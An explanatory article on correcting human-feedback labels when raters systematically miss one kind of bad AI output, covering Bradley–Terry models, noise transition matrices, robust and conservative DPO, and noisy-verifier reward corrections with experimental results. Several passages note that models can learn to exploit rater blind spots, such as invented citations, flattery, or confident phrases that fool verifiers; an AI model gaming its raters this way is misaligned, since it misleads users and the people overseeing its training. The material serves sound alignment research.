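# Correcting human feedback labels when raters systematically miss one kind of bad AI output

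## How human judgements train a model, and what it means to miss one kind of bad output

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Raters judge a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce what they approved of. The method can tolerate a fair number of wrong judgements, but it has more trouble when raters overlook a whole kind of fault. For example, raters might reliably catch rudeness but never look up references, so that answers with invented citations pass as good ones. Statisticians have studied wrong labels for decades, and many of their corrections start by estimating how often each kind of error occurs. Whether such a correction can recover the judgements raters would have given if they had noticed the fault depends partly on how training uses judgements.

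### From judgements to a training signal

The simplest judgement is a flag, a rater's mark that an output is bad. To make a training signal out of flags, developers fit a classifier, a model that reads an output and predicts the probability p that a rater would flag it. Each example carries y = 1 if a rater flagged the output and y = 0 if not, and training minimises the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

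With enough data, p approaches the share of such outputs that raters flag, and 1 − p can serve as a score. Meta has used a similar score based on approval instead of flags. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a classifier trained on a million examples of conversations with the Meta AI chatbot, labelled 1 if the user gave a "Love" reaction and 0 otherwise. Its score became one of three rewards in further training. The examples labelled 0 include both answers that users disliked and answers that they never reacted to. A missing flag is ambiguous in the same way, because the output may be fine or it may have a problem that nobody noticed.

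More often, raters compare. They see two outputs, A and B, for the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model (usually a language model with a small extra layer that yields a single number) gives each output a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula ties the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the two outputs have equal scores, raters pick A half the time. If A scores one point higher, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. The formula follows from a simple model of the rater. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who perceives each output's score plus a random disturbance and picks the output with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail),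 the probability of picking A is exactly the logistic function of the score difference. Under this model, raters sometimes contradict themselves because the disturbances are random.

Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen output is only better than the alternative shown, and not necessarily good. The reward model therefore learns nothing about citations from a pair in which both answers contain equally false ones.

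Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of what scored well. Left alone, this would drag the model a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from a reference model (the language model as it stood before this stage). Zeng and colleagues give the ideal solution in closed form: the trained model's probability for an output y is proportional to

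π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) turns that solution around. If the best model is a known function of the scores, then the scores are a function of the best model, and for two outputs to the same prompt

r(A) − r(B) = β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)]

The normalising constant is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The language model is therefore trained directly on any errors in the comparisons, and there is no reward model to inspect for their effects.

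### Slips and blind spots

Raters make two different kinds of error, and the difference matters. For example, suppose answer A admits that it has no source for a claim, while answer B cites a nonexistent reference for it. A fully informed judge would score A one point higher, and so would pick A 73% of the time.

If raters slip at random and record the opposite of that judge's choice in 20% of comparisons, they record A in 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or about 64%, of comparisons, and the fitted gap between the scores is 0.57 instead of 1. The preference looks weaker than it is, but A is still ahead, and more comparisons make its lead more certain. Random slips make a preference look weaker without reversing it, provided raters slip less than half the time.

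Now suppose the raters make no careless mistakes but never check references, and B looks better sourced to them by one point. They pick A 27% of the time, so the fitted gap is −1, and a million more comparisons would only make that estimate more precise. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case. If Bradley–Terry raters observe everything, unlimited comparisons determine the true scores up to a constant, because σ is one-to-one and each choice probability corresponds to exactly one score difference. Standard training recovers only how good the outputs look to the raters when they observe just part of what happened.

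Experiments with artificial slips are fairly reassuring. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite earlier measurements in which 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong. They used DPO to train models for summarising and dialogue on comparisons that they had corrupted at set rates. Even with 45% of the comparisons wrong, the trained model beat its starting point more than half the time, though above 40%, each further ten percentage points of noise could lower its win rate by 20 to 30 points. Three types of error did about the same damage at equal rates: a fixed chance of a flip, flips that become likelier as the two scores get closer, and an independent random error in each score. They concluded that the rate of noise matters and the type does not. But none of these errors is concentrated on one kind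 of output, so the conclusion holds for slips and there is no reason to extend it to blind spots.

Messy data also does not show that the errors are random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a widely used dataset of human feedback, the median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Raters this inconsistent could still all miss the same kind of bad output, and the variation in their scores would hide that shared error.

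*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the reward model learns a systematic shift in raters' choices as if it were preference, and that reinforcement learning can then enlarge it. The paper presents this as a plausible and testable mechanism, not a finding, but the closed-form solution above makes it easy to believe. With β = 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues mostly used, mistaking a gap of +1 for a gap of −1 multiplies the ideal model's odds of writing B over A by e^4, about 55. Lambert lists flattery among the biases that pass from raters into models this way, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it.

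### Error rates and the noise transition matrix

To correct labels one first has to say what the correct label is. The true label of an output is what a fully informed, careful judge would say of it. Three rates then describe how recorded judgements depart from the truth:

- the miss rate, m, is the probability that raters do not flag a bad output;
- the false-flag rate, a, is the probability that they flag a good one;
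- the flip rate, ε, is the probability that a recorded comparison is the reverse of the true preference.

(Published flip rates need some care. Gao and colleagues count any choice of the lower-scoring output as noise, so their rates include the ordinary wavering that the Bradley–Terry formula already allows for.)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 600 are good, 300 are rude and 100 contain invented citations. Raters miss 5% of the rude outputs and 90% of those with invented citations, and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones.

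| True kind | Outputs | Chance of a flag | Expected flags | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 2% | 12 | n/a |
| Rude | 300 | 95% | 285 | 15 |
| Invented citations | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 307 | 105 |

The raters miss 105 of the 400 bad outputs, an average miss rate of 26.25%. Of the 693 unflagged outputs, 90 (about one in eight) contain invented citations.

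A noise transition matrix collects such rates in one table. In the form that *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, uses, each row stands for a true label, each column for a recorded label, and each entry is the probability of that recorded label given that true label. With two labels, and with the numbers of the example filled in:

| True label | Recorded: no flag | Recorded: flag |
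|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 − a = 0.98 | a = 0.02 |
| Bad | m = 0.2625 | 1 − m = 0.7375 |

Each row adds up to 1. Some papers put the true labels in the columns, which is worth checking before using their formulas. The matrix predicts 600 × 0.02 + 400 × 0.7375 = 307 flags, the same as before, but it doesn't show which kind of bad output the raters missed. Raters who missed 26.25% of the rude outputs and 26.25% of the invented citations would produce the same matrix and 307 flags, but their feedback would train a very different model.

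### The label scheme decides what sort of noise this is

A single matrix fully describes the label noise only if every output with the same true label is equally likely to be mislabelled. Statisticians call this class-conditional noise, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes the assumption as all examples of a class sharing the same corruption behaviour. If the chance of a wrong label also depends on the output itself, the noise is input-dependent (the papers say "instance-dependent" or "feature-dependent"), and each output has its own matrix.

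Which of the two describes the raters in the example? With only "good" and "bad" as labels, their errors are input-dependent, because the class "bad" contains outputs with a miss rate of 5% and outputs with a miss rate of 90%. No output in the example has a miss rate of 26.25%. But give "invented citation" a label of its own and the same raters, making the same errors, produce class-conditional noise. Suppose that a rater who flags an output also names the fault, that raters never confuse the two faults, and that false flags on good outputs split evenly between them:

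| True label | Recorded: good | Recorded: rude | Recorded: invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rude | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Invented citation | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Every output in a row now has the same risks of being mislabelled, and the blind spot appears as the 0.90 in the bottom left corner. But somebody had to know about invented citations to draw up the labels, so a fault that nobody has thought of has no row. Even with the row, there is little evidence to work with, because raters would record about 16 invented citations per 1,000 outputs, and 6 of those would be false alarms.

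With the two-label scheme, the miss rate becomes a function m(x) of the output x, and the false-flag rate a function a(x). Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, require that m(x) + a(x) stay below 1 for every x. If the sum reached 1, a bad output would be no more likely to be flagged than a good one that looked just like it, so flags would not help tell the two apart. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) stresses that the recorded label has to be informative at each input, so a low average sum is not enough. In the example, the average sum is 0.28, but it is 0.92 for outputs with citations that raters do not check. Flags on those outputs still carry a little information, because a bad output has a 10% chance of being flagged and a good one has a 2% chance. At a miss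 rate of 98%, both chances would be 2% and the flags would carry no information.

*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) nevertheless describes class-conditional noise as the standard assumption, and adds that the assumption has worked in practice even where the noise may vary from one example to the next. A single fixed matrix is also much easier to estimate than one that changes with every input.

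### Three views of what can be done

One view is that knowing the error rates is enough, because one can use the class-conditional matrix of those rates to correct the training loss so that on average it equals the loss on true labels. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) credits this result to Patrini and colleagues. A second view, represented by Menon and colleagues, is that wrong labels can still lead to the right classification or ranking when error rates vary with the output, as long as they vary in suitable ways. A third view, which draws on Lang and colleagues, is that the problem starts before labelling, because raters can only judge what they observe, and that the remedy is to change the feedback itself.

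The disagreement is about three questions. How does using an average miss rate, such as 26.25%, affect a correction when 90 of the 105 misses fall on one kind of output? Can anyone measure the miss rate for a fault that raters do not notice? What does a model learn from the bad outputs that nobody flagged?

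## The case for correcting labels with known error rates

If developers know that raters miss about a quarter of all bad outputs, they can calculate the true number of bad outputs from the number flagged. The case for correcting labels is that the same arithmetic works inside a training loss, so training on enough faulty labels gives the same result as training on true labels. As long as the error rates are known, developers don't need to find better raters or have any output reviewed again.

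### From flags back to bad outputs

From here on, p is the probability that an output is bad, and q is the probability that raters flag it. A classifier trained on flags alone learns q.

An output can get a flag in two ways. It may be bad and the raters catch it, which has probability (1 − m)p, or it may be good and they flag it by mistake, which has probability a(1 − p). Adding the two gives

q = (1 − m)p + a(1 − p)

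and solving for p gives

p = (q − a)/(1 − m − a)

If the misses among the previous section's 1,000 outputs were spread evenly, the miss rate would be 26.25% for both rude outputs and invented citations, and the false-flag rate would stay at 2%. Raters would still flag 307 outputs, so q = 0.307 and p = (0.307 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.2625 − 0.02) = 0.4. The corrected estimate is therefore 400 bad outputs, which is the true number.

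The formula also works for each kind of output separately. Raters flag 73.75% of the rude outputs, and (0.7375 − 0.02)/0.7175 = 1, so the formula counts all of them as bad. It does the same for the invented citations. Raters also flag 2% of the good outputs, which the formula corrects to 0%.

### Building the correction into the loss

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari showed how to correct the loss for each training example. As El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) explain in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, this method turns a loss on noisy labels into an estimate of the loss on true labels that is unbiased, meaning right on average.

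Write ℓ(bad) for the loss on an output if its label is "bad", and ℓ(good) for the loss if its label is "good". The aim is to find two replacement losses, F for flagged outputs and U for unflagged ones, that average to the true loss whichever label is true:

for a bad output: (1 − m)F + mU = ℓ(bad)

for a good output: aF + (1 − a)U = ℓ(good)

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

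F = [(1 − a)ℓ(bad) − mℓ(good)]/(1 − m − a)

U = [(1 − m)ℓ(good) − aℓ(bad)]/(1 − m − a)

With the rates of the example, F = 1.366ℓ(bad) − 0.366ℓ(good) and U = 1.028ℓ(good) − 0.028ℓ(bad). Each flagged output therefore counts as 1.366 bad outputs and minus 0.366 good ones. The extra 0.366 stands in for the bad outputs that raters missed, and the negative term cancels the mistake of having counted those as good. The sums come out right for every kind:

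| True kind | Outputs | Expected flags | Expected without a flag | Bad outputs after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 12 | 588 | 0 |
| Rude | 300 | 221.25 | 78.75 | 300 |
| Invented citations | 100 | 73.75 | 26.25 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 307 | 693 | 400 |

The correction doesn't identify which unflagged outputs are bad. An invented citation that raters missed still counts as 1.028 good outputs, and only the average over many outputs is correct. That is usually enough for training, because a model learns from averages over many examples.

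In a 2017 paper on training neural networks, Patrini and colleagues extended the method to any number of labels and called it backward correction. If T is the noise transition matrix, with true labels in the rows, the two equations above mean that T times the list of replacement losses equals the list of true losses. Multiplying the true losses by the inverse of T therefore gives the replacement losses.

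In principle, this correction can handle a blind spot too. Inverting the previous section's three-label table gives a large weight to the few invented citations that raters catch. Each recorded one counts as 11.0 invented citations, minus 10.1 good outputs, plus 0.1 rude outputs. So a supporter can say that blind spots pose no special problem, as long as the matrix has a row for the fault and its entries are right.

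Forward correction, from the same 2017 paper, changes the prediction and leaves the loss alone. The model predicts p̂, the probability that the output is bad, and the developers convert it into a predicted probability of a flag:

q̂ = (1 − m)p̂ + a(1 − p̂)

They then apply the ordinary loss to q̂ and the recorded label. With enough data, that loss is smallest when q̂ equals q, which happens only when p̂ equals p. In the example, a model that predicts 40% of outputs are bad also predicts that raters will flag 30.7%, which matches the rate they record.

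The two corrections lead to the same best model but behave differently during training. The backward loss equals the true loss on average for every model, but it has no lower bound, whereas the forward loss never goes below zero. For a flagged output in the example, the backward loss is −1.366 log p̂ + 0.366 log(1 − p̂), which falls without limit as p̂ approaches 1, so a network large enough to memorise its training labels can keep lowering the loss without learning anything.

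### Comparisons

Comparisons have a single error rate, the flip rate ε, because recording B over A when A is better is the same mistake as recording A over B when B is better. Both m and a become ε, so 1 − m − a becomes 1 − 2ε.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the backward correction to DPO. Let L(A, B) be the ordinary DPO loss when raters recorded A as the winner, and L(B, A) the loss for the opposite record. When the record is "A beats B", robust DPO uses

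[(1 − ε)L(A, B) − εL(B, A)]/(1 − 2ε)

This corrected loss is unbiased. If the true choice is A, raters record it correctly with probability 1 − ε and reverse it with probability ε. Averaging the numerator over these two outcomes cancels the L(B, A) terms and leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L(A, B), which equals (1 − 2ε)L(A, B). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives the true loss, L(A, B).

Practitioners had already been using a simpler fix called conservative DPO, which Mitchell described in 2023. It is a form of label smoothing, which means treating each recorded winner as only probably the winner. Its loss is

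(1 − ε)L(A, B) + εL(B, A)

Conservative DPO's loss looks similar to robust DPO's, but its plus sign changes what the model learns. In the previous section's example of random slips, the flip rate is 20% and raters record A 64% of the time, so plain DPO fits a gap of 0.57 instead of 1. Robust DPO brings the gap back to 1. Conservative DPO fits 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 36%, or about 58%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34. The smoothing in effect applies the noise a second time, and more data doesn't help because the loss is minimized at the wrong gap. Smoothing may still be useful for stopping a model from becoming overconfident on a small dataset.

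The corrections also differ in how hard each comparison pushes the model. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight each recorded comparison has in plain DPO. When ε is 0.2, the added weight is 1/3. Reversed comparisons get this added weight too, so robust DPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction on those. The push is right on average because fewer than half of the comparisons are reversed.

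A forward correction for comparisons appeared in 2026. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derived the loss

−log[(e^Δ + k)/(e^Δ + 1)], where k = ε/(1 − ε)

and Δ is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε turns it into (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ), the predicted probability of the recorded choice once flips are taken into account. Their loss is therefore the forward correction up to a constant, which has no effect on training. Here the push from a comparison fades when the model strongly disagrees with it, so the model largely ignores labels that look like flips.

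Wang and colleagues also argue that it is safe to overestimate the flip rate. Their proof assumes that a fully informed judge would always pick the same output. If judges' choices instead vary according to the Bradley–Terry formula, overestimating the flip rate inflates the score gap. In the example above, with a true flip rate of 20%, assuming 30% gives a gap of 1.71 instead of 1. If the developers assume 40%, no finite gap is large enough to fit the data, and training keeps pushing the scores apart.

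### Rewards

When the task is mathematics or code, developers often replace raters with a verifier, a program or model that gives a reward of 1 to the answers it accepts and 0 to the ones it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the verifier's mistakes. In that paper, a false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. This is a missed bad output, so its rate is m. A false negative is a right answer that the verifier rejects, which corresponds to a false flag, so its rate is a.

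On average, a right answer receives a recorded reward of 1 − a and a wrong one receives m. Subtracting m and dividing by the difference between the two restores the true values:

corrected reward = (recorded reward − m)/(1 − m − a)

Suppose raters accept 10% of wrong answers (m = 0.1) and reject 20% of right ones (a = 0.2). After correction, an accepted answer scores 9/7 and a rejected one scores −1/7. Right answers then average 0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.

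Cai and colleagues also have a forward variant, which needs only the false-flag rate, a. For each sampled answer, reinforcement learning computes the change to the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely, and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the reward. The forward variant sets this weight to a for accepted answers and a − 1 for rejected ones, which gives 0.2 and −0.8 with the same rates as before. The weights average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average the model only moves away from wrong answers. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, this is the same as moving towards the right ones. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update equals the true one multiplied by 1 − m − a, where m is the miss rate, so the miss rate affects the length of the step but not its direction.

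Not needing the miss rate is an apparent advantage for blind spots, since developers don't know that rate, but the weights themselves achieve less than they seem to. Each weight is the recorded reward minus the constant 1 − a. Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the average update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, so uncorrected rewards would also push the model in the right direction on average. This result depends on the assumption that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Errors that fall evenly shrink the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model and add randomness to the updates, but they don't change which answers the training favours.

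The corrections can still help in practice, because real training uses small batches and limits the size of each step, and these make the constant matter. (A common way of normalising rewards, on the other hand, cancels the corrections completely.)

### What the corrections assume

The proofs above rely on five assumptions:

- The miss rate and the false-flag rate add up to less than 1. At exactly 1 the denominator is zero. For comparisons, the flip rate has to be below one half.
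- The noise is class-conditional. If the rates vary among outputs with the same true label, Cai and colleagues treat m and a as average rates and say that the correction no longer removes all of the bias, although both of their corrections still beat uncorrected training in a test where the error rates depended on the format of the answer.
- Developers know the rates. If they think raters miss 10% of bad outputs when the real figure is 26.25%, the formula gives 326 bad outputs in the running example instead of 400. Cai and colleagues deliberately gave their methods wrong rates and found that the backward correction got worse as the assumed rates rose above the true ones, while the forward variant hardly changed.
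- Given whether an answer is right, the verifier's errors don't depend on anything else about the answers the model samples. If wrong answers that open with a confident phrase are more likely to pass, the model can learn to write the phrase, and the correction will not prevent it.
- There is enough data to make up for the extra variance. Dividing by 1 − m − a magnifies random variation along with the signal.

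The last assumption is easy to underestimate. In the running example, developers need 1.7 times as many labels to estimate the share of bad outputs as precisely as they could with true labels. For comparisons, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as plain DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as much at 40%. If raters missed 90% of all bad outputs and still wrongly flagged 2% of good ones, each flag would have to count as more than 12 bad outputs, so a few accidental flags could change the result.

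### How well the corrections work on comparisons

Researchers can make most of these assumptions true by corrupting good labels at random at a rate they choose. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did this when training the large version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier to label the better of two continuations and kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed. They then trained on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the preferences reversed. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO. The robust DPO score matched that of plain DPO trained on unreversed labels.

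Applying the correction to a reward model before reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. Conservative smoothing scored 0.87, so in this case it did better than no correction.

Wang and colleagues also tested two newer models on more realistic tasks, dialogue and summarisation. They reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in datasets that already contained natural errors, then used GPT-5 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, which had not yet had preference training. To test reward models, they generated 20 answers with the starting model and used the reward model to choose one. The table gives average win rates in per cent.

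| What they trained | Plain loss | Conservative | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 71.4 | 70.7 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B | 65.9 | 63.6 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B | 75.5 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 79.4 |
| Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B | 63.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 70.1 |

These large gains for DPO suggest that correction is worthwhile even for messy real data. For reward models, though, the backward correction did little, while the forward correction added four to six points. Wang and colleagues tuned each method's settings for best performance, so the flip rates they assumed may not have been the true ones.

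Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) report a less favourable result in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They reversed some of the labels and gave robust DPO the exact rate of reversal. They used it to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, then measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to those of the same model trained with DPO on the original labels. A score of 50 means the two were equally good.

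| Share of labels reversed | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 |
| Average | 40.7 | 36.8 | 45.3 |

Robust DPO recovered most of the loss at a 10% flip rate and about a third at 30%, or half on average. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts full recovery only with more data. At a 30% flip rate, robust DPO should need about six times as many comparisons, but Luo and colleagues kept the number fixed. Conservative DPO did worse than no correction at every rate, as one would expect if it applies the noise twice.

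Two other methods in the same comparison averaged about 54, better than DPO on the original labels. They estimate which labels are likely to be wrong by checking which ones conflict with the partly trained model's predictions. So even when flips are random and developers know the exact rate, the rate isn't necessarily the most useful information. However, these methods depend on the model already being mostly right.

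Luo and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true preference was a known direction in a space of features. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, robust DPO reduced the relative error of the estimate from 0.632 to 0.406. But the angle between the estimated direction and the true one was 0.383 radians with or without the correction. The correction improved the estimated strength of the preferences but not their direction, which random flips hadn't biased.

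### How well they work on rewards

Cai and colleagues first tested their corrections with artificial errors. They trained small language models on mathematics problems, made the verifier accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 20% of right ones, and gave the corrections these true error rates. They report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to the results with perfect rewards. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B answered 73.9% correctly before training, 43.9% after training on uncorrected rewards, and about 74% after training with either correction. The drop to 43.9% is much larger than the theory would suggest, since uncorrected updates should still move the model in the right direction on average. It probably reflects unstable training, which the corrections happened to prevent.

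El Mansouri and colleagues ran a similar test on school mathematics problems, and one result is hard to explain as the recovery of true labels. With the same artificial error rates, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0%, but the model reached only 65.7% with perfect rewards. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, discouraging the model from fitting its training data too closely. In this experiment, training subtracted the average reward of all answers to the same problem, so the correction only multiplied the differences between rewards by 1/(1 − m − a). This has the same effect as weakening the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which requires no knowledge of error rates.

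Other runs fit the theory better. When the verifier accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of right ones, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 62.2% to 68.3%, about halfway to the 74.3% it reached with perfect rewards.

With real verifiers, the assumptions hold only roughly. Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker that compares final answers, and had a small language model recheck about a tenth of the answers it rejected. They estimated the false-flag rate from the results and applied the forward variant. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in a single attempt across six mathematics benchmarks.

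| Model | Before training | Checker alone | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 43.1 |

The gains are small but consistent. They come from the correction, not just the second opinions, because simply accepting the answers the second model approved gave lower scores on all four models. But when each model had eight attempts per problem, the correction helped only two of the four. More importantly for blind spots, the experiment corrects only for right answers that the checker rejected. Cai and colleagues treat the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers as negligible, which is reasonable for a strict program that compares numbers but much less so for people who don't check references.

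El Mansouri and colleagues estimated and corrected for both error rates in three existing reward models. Their largest gain was 6.7 points, which raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. The reward model in that case accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. The same language model gained 4.5 points with a reward model that accepted 22% of wrong answers and rejected 32% of right ones.

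Only one of the three, a reward model for code, missed most bad outputs. It accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of right ones. With it, the correction raised one language model's score from 9.0% to 10.5% and the other's from 8.55% to 8.68%. Both language models were weak at the task, so the high miss rate may not fully explain these small gains. But the formula does give reason to expect trouble, because at those rates 1 − m − a is about 0.24, so the correction multiplies the noise in each reward by more than four.

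## The case for error rates that vary with the output

The corrections in the previous section assume that raters miss all bad outputs at the same rate, but the rate can vary systematically between outputs. If raters more often miss bad answers that are long, technical or full of references, developers can observe those features, and a model might learn how the miss rate depends on them. A correction could then use a different rate for each output.

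### A separate correction for each output

The formula for recovering bad outputs from flags still works when the error rates vary. With every quantity now depending on the output x, Menon and colleagues write it as

p(x) = (q(x) − a(x))/(1 − m(x) − a(x))

As before, p is the chance that the output is bad and q is the chance that raters flag it. Suppose half of the answers with references contain an invented reference, and raters miss 90% of those answers and wrongly flag 2% of the others. They then flag 6% of all answers with references, and the formula correctly gives p = (0.06 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.90 − 0.02) = 0.5.

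The training loss changes in the same way. Each output gets the replacement losses F and U from the previous section, calculated with its own m(x) and a(x), and the average still equals the loss on true labels.

Developers who know m(x) for every output can therefore correct for a blind spot. But where the miss rate is high, a small error in m(x) changes the corrected estimate a lot. If raters miss 90% of the invented references but developers think they miss 85%, the formula estimates that 31% of these answers are bad. If developers think raters miss 95%, the estimate is 133%, which is impossible.

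### What training can get right without knowing the rates

Menon and colleagues mostly study what happens when nobody knows m(x) or a(x). Their strongest result covers errors that depend on the output but not on its true label, so that m(x) = a(x) = f(x), with f(x) always below one half. Substituting f into the formula and rearranging gives

q(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x))(p(x) − 1/2)

The factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive, so q is above one half exactly when p is. An output that is 80% likely to be bad gets a flag 62% of the time if f is 0.3, and 53% of the time if f is 0.45. Either way, a classifier that predicts the more common label calls it bad. The best classifier for the recorded labels is therefore also the best for the true ones, however f varies. Errors make that classifier harder to find. A trained classifier's shortfall from the best possible accuracy on true labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2f)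 times its shortfall on recorded labels, where f is the highest error rate, and this factor is ten when f is 0.45. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the best classifier, and a linear model might not be.

This result applies well to comparisons because a comparison has a single flip rate. In the earlier example, a fully informed judge picks A, the answer that admits it has no source, 73% of the time. If raters flip 40% of comparisons of this type, they still pick A 55% of the time, and the fitted gap between the scores shrinks from 1 to 0.19 but keeps its sign. Raters who never check references, however, pick A only 27% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of 100%, above the limit of 50%.

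The guarantee also holds only for a cut-off of one half. For a general cut-off t, Menon and colleagues show that p(x) is above t exactly when q(x) is above t + f(x)(1 − 2t). A developer who wants to block every answer with at least a 20% chance of being bad would therefore have to know f(x), because the right cut-off for q(x) is 20% where raters make no errors and 44% where they make errors 40% of the time.

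Missed flags don't satisfy the condition, because raters who overlook a fault have a high miss rate (m) and a low false-flag rate (a). When the two rates differ, an output is more likely bad than good if its chance of being flagged is above (1 − m + a)/2. In the running example, that cut-off is 48.5% for possible rudeness but only 6% for unchecked references, so a classifier that uses 50% for everything will pass every invented citation.

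### Ranking outputs when errors depend on the label

Many uses of feedback need only a ranking. If outputs that are more likely to be bad always get more flags, a model trained on flags will put outputs in the right order even if its probabilities are wrong. Menon and colleagues prove that this happens for what they call boundary-consistent noise, which has to meet three conditions:

- The error rates depend on the output only through a score that puts outputs in the same order as p(x).
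- Both error rates are highest for borderline outputs, where p(x) is near one half, and fall (or at least don't rise) towards the clear cases on either side.
- The difference m(x) − a(x) never increases as outputs get worse.

The ranking can fail without the last condition. In an example adapted from one of their counterexamples, raters never miss a bad output, and they wrongly flag good outputs only among those that were more likely good than bad, where they flag half of the good ones. An output with a 45% chance of being bad then gets flagged 72.5% of the time, while one with a 55% chance gets flagged only 55% of the time.

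Menon and colleagues consider errors near the boundary a reasonable model of human labelling, because people make more mistakes on harder cases. They tested this case with the Isotron, an existing algorithm that alternates between fitting a weighted sum of the features and fitting a non-decreasing curve that turns this sum into a probability. It doesn't need to be given the error rates, because the curve accounts for their effect. They trained it to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping more of the labels on digits that were easy to confuse, which is the pattern of error that the theory assumes. With 30% of the labels flipped, it classified 95.7% of the test digits correctly, compared with 94.5% for ordinary regularised regression. With 45% flipped, the figures were 80.9% and 68.7%.

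Error rates that vary with the output can reverse the ranking of answers. An answer with an invented citation is bad, so p = 1, but if raters miss this fault 90% of the time, they flag the answer with probability 0.10. A borderline answer whose possible faults are all of a kind that raters look for might have p = 0.5, a miss rate of m = 0.05 and a false alarm rate of a = 0.02. Raters flag it with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.485, nearly five times as often as the answer with the invented citation.

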